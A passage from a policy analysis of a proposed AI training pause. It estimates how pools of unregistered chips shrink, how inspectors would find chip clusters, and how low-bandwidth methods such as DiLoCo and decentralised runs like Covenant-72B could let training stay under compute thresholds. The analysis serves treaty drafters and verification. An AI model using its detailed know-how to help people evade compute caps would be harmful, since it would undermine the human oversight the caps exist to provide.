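Suppose 10,000 unregistered H100s are working when a pause begins and 15 per cent are lost each year. After five years, 10,000 × 0.85^5, or about 4,400, are left, and after ten years about 2,000. That rate is rather high if only failures count, since it is close to what you would get by counting every interruption at Meta as a dead chip. A cautious drafter should also consider lower rates.

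| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,700 | 6,000 |
| 9% | 6,200 | 3,900 |
| 15% | 4,400 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 2,400 | 560 |

If the pool shrinks by 15 per cent a year, nearly 70 per cent of the computation it could perform in ten years falls in the first five. Used hardware is therefore most dangerous early in a pause, when the register is also least complete.

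Waiting for the chips to fail does not protect a low cap, though. The 2,000 chips that still work could together perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days, at the 8-bit speed and 50 per cent utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume. At a steady loss of 15 per cent a year, the pool would take about forty years to fall to the limit of 16 chips.

The pool shrinks only if no new chips enter it. If 1,000 H100-equivalents a year were diverted from new production, about 7,300 would be working after ten years instead of 2,000, and the pool would eventually settle near 6,700. That diversion would be one part in 35,000 of the capacity sold in 2026, whereas Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China is about one part in 33 of the world stock. Over ten years, then, tracking new chips from the factory does more to limit the pool than finding every old one, and a small failure in that tracking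 can cancel most of the natural loss.

Chips of different ages that still work can also be used in the same training run, although the slow chips hold back the fast ones unless the software gives the slow ones less work.

### Which groups inspectors can find

Inspectors also need to know how the chips are grouped. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips in one place would be easy to find, and 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their timetable for registering existing chips starts with the largest groups.

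| Group size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration | Most useful means within a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellites |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, interviews, compensation, undercover operations, black-market monitoring |
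| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, compensation, undercover operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

For groups of 10,000 or fewer, the targets roughly match the time a group would need to reach the training cap. If inspectors kept to the timetable, few groups could complete a forbidden run from scratch before joining the register. However, the draft's binding text sets a 120-day deadline for every group above the limit, which contradicts the two years that the timetable in its appendix allows for groups of 16 to 100. The appendix is probably more realistic, and keeping the 120-day deadline would put many owners and governments in breach merely because of slow paperwork.

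Scher and colleagues assume that a few very large clusters hold most of the chips, so most of the world's capacity would be registered in the first days. Small groups of chips could still be missed, and 100 groups of 100 chips would total 10,000 chips, though that is only about 0.02% of a stock of 55 million.

The methods in the table also assume a government that wants to find the chips. If the government is hiding them, foreign inspectors cannot count on its police or on undercover operations. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to rely more on sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers, which they rate as very useful for international checks even on small groups. Sales records are less useful for smuggled chips, because the paper trail ends with a middleman.

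### Broken, surplus and loose chips

Under the draft, broken, surplus and retired chips all count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without permission, which matters because good memory from one dead chip could help repair another. The drafters also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them in.

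Without this rule, an owner could claim that any missing chip had died, and inspectors could not disprove it. About 7 million H100-equivalents were sold before 2025. After two years, 6.3 million of them would still work if 5 per cent failed each year, and 5.1 million if 15 per cent did. Both rates are plausible, and the difference between the two totals is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China.

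The draft is less strict about loose chips, those in groups too small to declare. Governments must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone assembles a larger group, but they need not register every chip. According to the draft, few loose chips are likely to remain once the larger groups are registered. Even 0.1% of a stock of 55 million H100-equivalents would be 55,000, so inspectors should check this estimate against sales records before relying on it.

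Chips that left service before the agreement are harder to count because nobody certified their destruction. Some went to scrap, some to repair shops and some to new owners. An inspector can accept the last known owner's word, or count every such chip as possibly working and reduce the total each year by a cautious loss rate. The second method overestimates the number of working chips at first, but it doesn't remove a missing chip from the estimate merely because someone said it was broken.

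## How one training run is split across many sites

A hundred unregistered groups of 100 chips threaten a pause far more if they can train one model together than if each has to train its own. The usual methods don't allow this, because they need links between the groups that are thousands of times faster than a household internet connection. Since 2023 researchers have found ways to train over much slower links, but these waste some computation, which the margin formula accounts for through distribution efficiency.

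### Why training normally needs fast links

In data parallelism, the usual arrangement, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training data. It uses the model's errors to calculate a gradient, a list with one correction for every parameter. The groups then average their gradients and all apply the result, so they begin the next step with identical copies. Every step therefore requires the groups to share as many numbers as the model has parameters.

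Epoch AI works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, with its 671 billion parameters, over links of 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for a household. The training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps. If each correction takes 32 bits, and a site has to send one full list and receive another, then each step needs

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

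or about eight days. At that rate 235,000 steps take about 5,000 years. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated a model of the same size and found that it needs links of 324 gigabits per second for the chips to spend even half their time computing.

### DiLoCo: exchanging less often

The simplest remedy is to let each site take many steps before it exchanges anything. Researchers had tried this for years on smaller problems. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, made it work for language models at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication", and one round goes as follows, where θ stands for the shared weights:

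1. Each site i copies the shared weights: θᵢ = θ.
2. It trains its copy alone for H steps on its own share of the data.
3. It sends the difference between where it started and where it ended: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average the differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An outer update changes the shared weights: v ← μv + Δ, then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv). The next round starts from the new θ.

With μ = 0 and η = 1, the last step would replace the shared weights with the average of the sites' weights. The running total v adds momentum, so changes that point in the same direction round after round grow larger. Douillard and colleagues got their best results with μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. Averaging works because copies that start from the same weights usually stay close enough for their average to be a good model.

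In the main experiments H was 500, which cuts the traffic 500-fold and would reduce Epoch AI's 5,000 years to about ten. The largest model had only 400 million parameters. A model with 150 million, trained across eight sites, reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of computation. The same computation gave a better result, 14.72, when it was used for eight times as many consecutive steps, but that took eight times as long.

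The method also works over poor connections. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity 2.9 per cent worse, and giving every site a 50 per cent chance of missing each exchange made it at most 2.1 per cent worse. Charles and colleagues later found that long gaps between exchanges do less harm in larger models. In their simulation of the 671-billion-parameter model, exchanging every 100 steps reduces the link speed needed to keep chips computing half the time from 324 to 4.3 gigabits per second, and exchanging every 300 steps reduces it to 1.7. Both speeds are far below the 25 gigabits per second at which MIRI's draft counts connected chips as one group, so the draft must cover distant sites through its separate rule about chips that work on one job.

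### SparseLoCo: sending less each time

DiLoCo still sends one number for every parameter, and most of these numbers are tiny. SparseLoCo sends only the largest. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how they used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Dropping the small corrections for good would harm the model, so each site keeps them in an error buffer e and adds them to its next update:

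- uᵢ = βeᵢ + Δᵢ (the new difference plus most of what the site held back before)
- sᵢ = the largest values of uᵢ, rounded (what the site sends)
- eᵢ ← uᵢ − sᵢ (what it holds back for next time)

With β = 0.95, as in Covenant-72B, a correction that is the same every round can build up in the buffer to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times its original size, so it is eventually sent even if it starts well below the cut-off.

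SparseLoCo divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2^12 = 4,096. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per value would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as much.

For a model with 72 billion parameters, the full update would be 288 gigabytes and take 6.4 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. The compressed update is about 2 gigabytes and takes 2 minutes 38 seconds. The sites in Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full updates after every step.

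Each site uploads those 2 gigabytes and also downloads the updates of all the others. With 20 sites, the download comes to about 37 gigabytes per round, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average on links limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. These figures are inconsistent, since the upload alone would take more than two minutes at 110 megabits per second. Perhaps the links were faster than the stated limits. For a network of many sites, a drafter should calculate the download as well as the upload.

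There is also a limit to how roughly a site can round its update. When a Google team compressed updates for a model with 2 billion parameters, using 4 bits per value raised the loss, the error in predicting text, by only 0.09 per cent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent and 1 bit by 83 per cent. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, probably because the error buffer recovers what the rounding removes.

### Streaming DiLoCo: exchanging while training continues

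DiLoCo sends nothing between sites for hundreds of steps, then sends the whole update at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of DiLoCo that divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanges them at staggered times. With two fragments and H = 100, one is exchanged at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, but the link never has to carry more than half the model at a time.

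The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own version, which has changed in the meantime. Douillard and colleagues send the differences at 4 bits per value. In their simulations, sites training models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters could spend 95 per cent of their time computing with links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second. To match that, ordinary training would need links of 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively. The required bandwidth hardly grows with model size because a larger model also takes longer to compute each step, leaving more time to send the fragment.

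These techniques do not combine freely. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried the overlap without the fragments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The fragments apparently keep training stable as well as spreading the traffic. A forecast that multiplies the best saving from every paper will therefore overstate what an evader could do.

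### Decoupled DiLoCo: slow, failing and mixed chips

All the methods so far make the fast sites wait for the slowest, and a site that fails can stop the whole run. This would be a serious handicap for anyone training on old or second-hand chips. In April 2026 Google researchers largely removed it with the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a fragment once a minimum number of sites have contributed, and in most of the experiments that minimum was one. It waits a little longer for more sites to contribute if there is time before the sites need the result.

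A site that has done more work counts for more. Its weight in the average is

w = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps),

counted since its last update. Suppose one site has processed 8 million tokens in 8 steps and another 4 million in 4 steps. Their weights are in the ratio of 8 to 4, so the slower site counts half as much. If the slower site had instead needed 8 small steps for its 4 million tokens, its weight would be 4 × 0.5 = 2, a quarter of the other's.

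The team tested mixed hardware with eight sites, four of them on one type of TPU (Google's own AI chip) and four on another. The paper names the pair as v5e and v5p in one place and as v6e and v5p in another. The slowest sites were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10 per cent of artificial variation. They then trained a model with 2 billion parameters under three rules for waiting:

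| Rule | Time spent on useful work | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight sites | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Continue as soon as one site is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Continue with one, but use spare time to include more | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the last rule, the mixed chips lost no time waiting and trained a model about as good as the one from the run that waited for all the chips. The paper mentions collecting older generations of chips for extra computing power as a use for the method.

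It is less certain how far this carries over to a pool of used chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, a much wider gap than 18 per cent. However, the method depends on the speed of each site, and a site can make up for slow chips by having more of them. The test was also small, using about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, a three-thousandth of MIRI's training cap. A drafter should assume that mixing chip generations works but that the size of the loss is unknown.

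The paper's results also favour old hardware, because slow chips give each exchange longer to finish and so need less bandwidth. With 4-bit updates, training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres and keeping the chips busy 90 per cent of the time takes 0.75 gigabits per second if a step lasts one second, and 0.15 if it lasts five. Ordinary training would need 183 and 37 gigabits per second respectively.

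The other result is that splitting a run across sites helps it cope with chip failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, a chip fails every 26 seconds on average. Ordinary training did useful work only 58 per cent of the time, even when it could drop and replace broken chips, compared with 88 per cent for training on eight decoupled sites. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper gives a rule of thumb that a run with M sites copes with failures as well as a single site with M times fewer chips. The simulation depends on the total number of failures, so eight sites should also tolerate chips that fail eight times as often. The loss rates discussed for old chips would then do little to interrupt a run, although they would still reduce the number of chips available.

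The researchers simulated the failures, but they also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did in one data centre. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived because the test had no reserved bandwidth, whereas a company would reserve it for a large run.

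Sites can also join partway through a run. In another experiment, the number of sites rose from 4 to as many as 16 for part of the run, and the run took 38 per cent less time with no clear loss of quality. A new site first has to copy the weights and training state, together about three times the size of the model, from another site, while the others continue training.

### Splitting the model itself

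In every method above, each site holds the whole model. Pipeline parallelism instead divides the model so that each site holds only some of its layers. A batch passes through each site's layers in turn, and the corrections pass back through the sites in reverse order. Sites with little memory, including those using gaming cards, can then help train a model that none of them could hold alone.

The drawback is that the sites have to send data for every token and cannot wait hundreds of steps between exchanges. Covenant-72B was not trained this way, but its dimensions show roughly how heavy the load would be. Between two layers, each token is represented by 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16-bit precision. A link of 100 megabits per second carries about 760 tokens a second at that size, so the model's 1.1 trillion training tokens would take about 46 years to cross a single link. Running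 several chains of sites in parallel would divide that time by the number of chains.

Epoch AI describes two lines of work on this problem. SWARM, from 2023, passes the work along a chain of whichever unreliable machines are available. Its developers pointed out that larger models help, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sites must send for each token but quadruples the calculation, so the chips spend relatively less time waiting. Protocol Models, from the company Pluralis, restricts the numbers passed between layers to a much smaller range of patterns, compressing them up to 100 times. A hundredfold saving would reduce the 46 years to about 170 days. Pluralis has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. This approach is less mature than DiLoCo, and inspectors should follow it mainly because it would weaken the protection that memory gives.

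### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at tasks. The attempts do not depend on each other, so machines anywhere can share this work. They send back text, a few kilobytes for an attempt of a thousand tokens.

The larger transfers are to the machines, because each one needs the current weights. At 16-bit precision, a model with 72 billion parameters is 144 gigabytes, which takes more than three hours to download at 100 megabits per second. But training still works if the attempts come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so the machines can keep using the old weights while the new ones download.

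Producing the attempts also takes more chip time than learning from them, since memory speed limits how fast a chip can write text. In INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralised run of this kind, the machines that produced attempts supplied four times as much computation as the machines that trained on them. From outside, the machines producing attempts look like any others that answer questions, so this kind of training, which MIRI's post-training cap has to limit, is especially hard to tell from inference.

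### What distribution costs

Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight reduces model quality as much as losing a third of the computation, so an evader needs 1.5 times as much computation to train an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the computation needed by another 1.5, then 10,000 sites need about 6 times as much as one site. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive.

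The estimate rests on the measurements of Charles and colleagues, who trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight copies, each standing in for a site. They fitted a formula to the results:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Here N is the number of parameters and M is the number of sites. To cancel the effect of M, the model has to grow by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118. In these experiments the amount of training text grew in step with the model, so computation rises with the square of N and therefore grows by a factor of M^0.236. This gives slightly higher figures than Epoch AI's method.

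| Sites | Extra computation, from Epoch AI's figure | Extra computation, from the fitted formula | Distribution efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 0.61–0.67 |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 3.0 times | 0.34–0.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | 5.1 times | 0.20–0.26 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 times | 8.8 times | 0.11–0.17 |

Both columns come from the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They probably overstate the extra computation needed to train a large model across a few sites. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 per cent above that of ordinary training at 35 million parameters but only 1.1 per cent above it at 2.4 billion. Under the fit that Charles and colleagues give for ordinary training, these gaps correspond to computation penalties of about 2.2 times and about 1.25 times. With two copies, there was no penalty in the largest models, at 4 and 10 billion parameters.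 A compute-optimal run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 90 billion parameters, nearly forty times as many as the largest model in the eight-copy tests. A cautious drafter should therefore assume an efficiency of at least 0.8 for eight sites.

For thousands of sites, the table may overstate what an evader could achieve. In the original experiments of Douillard and colleagues, each site did a fixed amount of work, so going from 8 sites to 64 used eight times as much computation, but it lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. One reason is that the sites have to share each batch. Splitting DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens among 10,000 sites gives each one 6,300 tokens, about three passages of the length that Charles and colleagues used. If the sites take larger batches instead, the run gets fewer updates from the same text.

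The updates from separate sites also have little in common. Decoupled DiLoCo found that they are almost at right angles to one another, so the average of M updates is only 1/√M as long as each one. With 16 sites, the shared weights therefore move only a quarter as far as a single site's update would move them. The paper corrected for this by averaging the updates' lengths and directions separately. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained across 16 sites, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. Part of the loss in performance from distributed training thus comes from flaws in the methods that further research can fix, which is a reason for a pause to restrict this research too.

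Rahman's estimates of distribution efficiency are lower than those in the table because they include other losses, such as those from compression and from chips waiting for an exchange. Anyone using the margin formula can count this waiting time under either utilisation or distribution efficiency, but not both.

Memory sets a separate limit, because with DiLoCo each site has to hold the whole model. In 32-bit numbers, the weights and the usual training state take 12 bytes per parameter, and DiLoCo adds 8 more for the shared weights and their momentum. Douillard and colleagues keep most of this extra data in ordinary computer memory, so it increases high-bandwidth memory use by only 2 per cent for a model with 100 billion parameters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough for about 100 billion parameters if no space is set aside for intermediate results. Memory therefore starts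 to restrict sites of that size only at about the training cap. Smaller sites could train a smaller model on more text, as in the earlier example of 10 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, but the result would be somewhat worse for the same computation.

### Whether equal loss means an equal model

All these efficiency figures depend on how well the model predicts text, but two models that predict text equally well can still differ in what else they can do. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, looked for such a difference in nanochat, a small open-source chatbot with about 550 million parameters. They trained it once normally and once with DiLoCo on eight workers, then gave both versions the same further training in conversation and problem-solving.

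The DiLoCo version learned smoothly at first but gained almost nothing from the later stages. On MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 24.7 per cent, no better than guessing, while the ordinary version scored 33.0. Switching to ordinary training after the first stage did not help. Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal organisation in a way that later training could not repair.

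Their experiment does not quite show this, because the losses did not match. The DiLoCo version's loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher at the end of the first stage. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of 0.045 for a model of the same size with eight copies. The two teams trained on different text, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, a gap three or four times as large suggests poor settings as much as a flaw in the method.

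Decoupled DiLoCo repeated the comparison with a model ten times larger, trained on a trillion tokens. Before post-training, the distributed and ordinary versions averaged almost the same on text tests, 69.8 and 70.1. Afterwards the distributed version was well ahead in school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8), slightly ahead in programming and multilingual questions, and behind on a harder version of MMLU (18.6 against 21.4). No score collapsed, so a drafter should not count on distributed models being useless after post-training. But the two versions differed by several points in some abilities despite their nearly equal averages, so an efficiency of 0.8 measured by loss could be higher or lower for the ability that matters most for a pause.

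## What training over ordinary internet connections has achieved

Several start-ups have used these methods to train language models over ordinary internet connections, on chips owned by many people or organizations. The largest run used nearly half the computation that MIRI's cap allows.

### One owner or many

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute chips and no central body controls them. No project is fully decentralised yet, because somebody still admits the contributors or runs the central software.

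A government or company with hidden chips would use distributed training, because it can trust its own sites, pay for good links and keep the run secret. Decentralised training suits people who have few chips each, such as an open-source community that rejects the pause. They have to recruit contributors, usually in public, so inspectors would probably hear of the run early. Stopping it could be harder, since the contributors may live in dozens of countries and answer to no single organisation.

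All the runs below were public projects. Someone training covertly on their own chips would avoid many of the difficulties these projects faced, such as strangers submitting bad work, and should do at least as well with the same chips.

### The runs up to March 2026

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, released INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in December 2024. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 contributors took part at once, each with eight H100s. According to Lidin and colleagues, the contributors trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about eight. The model scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, which is poor, since guessing gives 25. But Epoch AI rates it about level with a conventional model of the same period and similar training compute, so distributing the training seems to have done little harm to its performance.

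Nous Research later trained Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens. The run took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. Yet the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run mainly as proof that training over the internet works at this size, and says later runs will aim for quality.

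INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's next project, applied reinforcement learning to an existing open model, QwQ-32B. More than 800 machines produced the attempts at tasks. When the run began, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 409* that success would further change the number of potential players in advanced AI. The finished model seems to perform worse than QwQ-32B. Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the decentralised method or problems common to reinforcement learning at the time caused this. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

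Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the largest decentralised training run on record. Training its 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the 10^24 cap in MIRI's draft but 48 times the 10^22 threshold at which the draft requires prior approval. The organisers could hardly have obtained that approval, because the draft puts inspectors on site and this run was spread across many locations.

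The organisers expected each contributor to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. A B200 performs up to 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so eight of them are about 18 H100-equivalents, just above MIRI's limit of 16 for an unregistered group. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz says renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour and objects that almost nobody can afford to join such a network, however open its rules. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, is developing a rival method.

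At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, and the organisers paid them through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. A program tested samples of their work by measuring how much each update reduced the model's error, and penalised suspected copying. On average, 24 contributors submitted updates in each round and the run used 17 of the submissions, leaving about 30 per cent unused.

Lidin and colleagues report a compute utilisation of 94.5 per cent, meaning the share of time that the chips spent computing instead of exchanging updates. Utilisation as the margin formula defines it was much lower. In each round, a contributor ran 30 steps of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, which comes to 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes. That takes 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP, about 24 per cent of the most that eight B200s could do in that time, or 22 per cent if the time spent exchanging updates is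 included. The usual assumption of 40 per cent is therefore probably too high for a volunteer network.

### How good Covenant-72B is

Lidin and colleagues compare the model with two trained in ordinary data centres: K2, from the open-source project LLM360, and LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. The FLOP figures below are based on six operations per parameter per token.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
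|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches a model that used almost twice as much computation, but the comparison is not controlled, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. The models differ in their data, their training recipes and the way they divide text into tokens, and by 2025 developers knew much more about selecting good data than Meta did in 2023. The Covenant team also finished training with 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality text, over a quarter of it instructions, which may have helped on exams like MMLU. Lidin and colleagues suspect that data and recipes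 explain most of the model's weaker scores, and the same could be true of its stronger ones. The table is good evidence that decentralised training can produce a competent model of this size. To measure how much performance was lost by distributing the training, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in one place.

Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026. A lack of computation did not hold it back. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, after training with about a third as much computation as Covenant-72B.

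### Runs since March 2026

In April the founder of Covenant AI left Bittensor, accusing one of its co-founders of controlling the supposedly decentralised network. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), other participants restarted the training network from its public code and announced a May training run for a trillion-parameter model. That summer they produced Teutonic-I, a model with 8.6 billion parameters.

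Teutonic-I came out of a 70-day contest. Anyone could download the current best version, train it further by any method, and submit the result. If the new version predicted text clearly better, it replaced the current best, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an MMLU score of 75.3, well above Covenant-72B's, although without a check for test questions in the training data. The contestants needed no fast links between them, since each trained alone and only had to transfer a file of about 17 gigabytes. They could also use any hardware for as long as they liked, so the total FLOP is hard to establish. A compute cap has to cover a model's whole training history, including work by people who never coordinated with each other.

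Pluralis instead split one model among many small machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors' machines helped train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Most of these machines had gaming or similar graphics cards, and no more than about 60 took part at once. Pluralis ran another 44 machines itself, including all those that held the first and last parts of the model.

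The run processed 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion FLOP that the chips could have performed at full speed. The pool's combined maximum speed was therefore about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, equal to only 41 H100s. Relative to its maximum speed, the pool processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster training a similar model. At this rate, the pool would need more than three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

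Pluralis-8B matters to someone drafting a pause mainly because it ran on such mixed hardware. In smaller experiments with one-billion-parameter models, the method worked even when some chips were ten times faster than others. The gap between an A100 and an H100 is much smaller, so differences in speed alone would not keep old chips out of such a run.

Macrocosmos's Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training run was far smaller. Macrocosmos split the 100-billion-parameter model among 48 A100s in five American data centres. The chips trained it about 65 per cent as fast as they would have in one place. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so the run took only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. A model of that size would normally need some 2 trillion tokens, which would take about seven years at the speed Cruz reports.

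0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025, but a parameter count cannot settle such a claim, as Orion-100B illustrates.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
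| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3% |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 0.07% |

### How far such runs could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. Frontier runs used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralised ones. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five and a half years.

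The runs since then do not fit that trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came 15 months later. That is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than that of frontier training runs. At 20 times a year, the largest run would have passed 4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, and no published run comes close. With so few runs, a single large one could bring growth back to the trend, but a drafter should treat 20 times a year as a high estimate.

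Epoch AI thinks internet connections will not limit the size of these training runs. INTELLECT-1 used only simple ways of reducing traffic. Sending updates at 4 bits instead of 8, and only a quarter of the values, would cut traffic eightfold and allow a model eight times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so the run could use 8 × 8 = 64 times as much compute. Exchanging updates while training continues could double the model size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would raise training compute from INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI expects some loss of quality and does not expect every combination to work.

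It is less optimistic about finding the chips. The companies with the most chips can build data centres that train more efficiently, so they have little reason to join such a network. Epoch AI put the speed of the largest network, which trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of the speed of the largest data centres. That estimate looks too high. It is close to the combined maximum 8-bit speed of the average number of active chips, but the run's batch sizes and timing imply that only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s went into training the model.

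To see how large a network could become, Epoch AI looked at two earlier ones, including Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that rate, it would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training run used. Kryś and colleagues warn that simulating proteins is very different from training AI, so the number gives only a rough idea of scale.

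The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose miners have invested about $30 billion in equipment. Their machines cannot train AI models, but the same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an estimate of what people might fund if a network rewarded them well. Covenant-72B paid its contributors but attracted a tiny fraction of that investment.

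Epoch AI concludes from these cases that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that growth could continue at the current pace for three to six years. These estimates are slightly inconsistent, because at the current pace of 20 times a year, runs would grow 5,000-fold in less than three years. Epoch AI's main conclusion is that decentralised training is unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

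### Whether these runs matter for policy

In autumn 2024, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that distributed training could make compute thresholds ineffective. If the law required data centres to identify every customer who used more than a certain amount of computation, an evader would know to split the run among three or four data centres to avoid the check. He expected the methods to improve because almost everyone in AI would benefit from them, though he thought a run on volunteers' computers, in the style of Folding@home, was unlikely.

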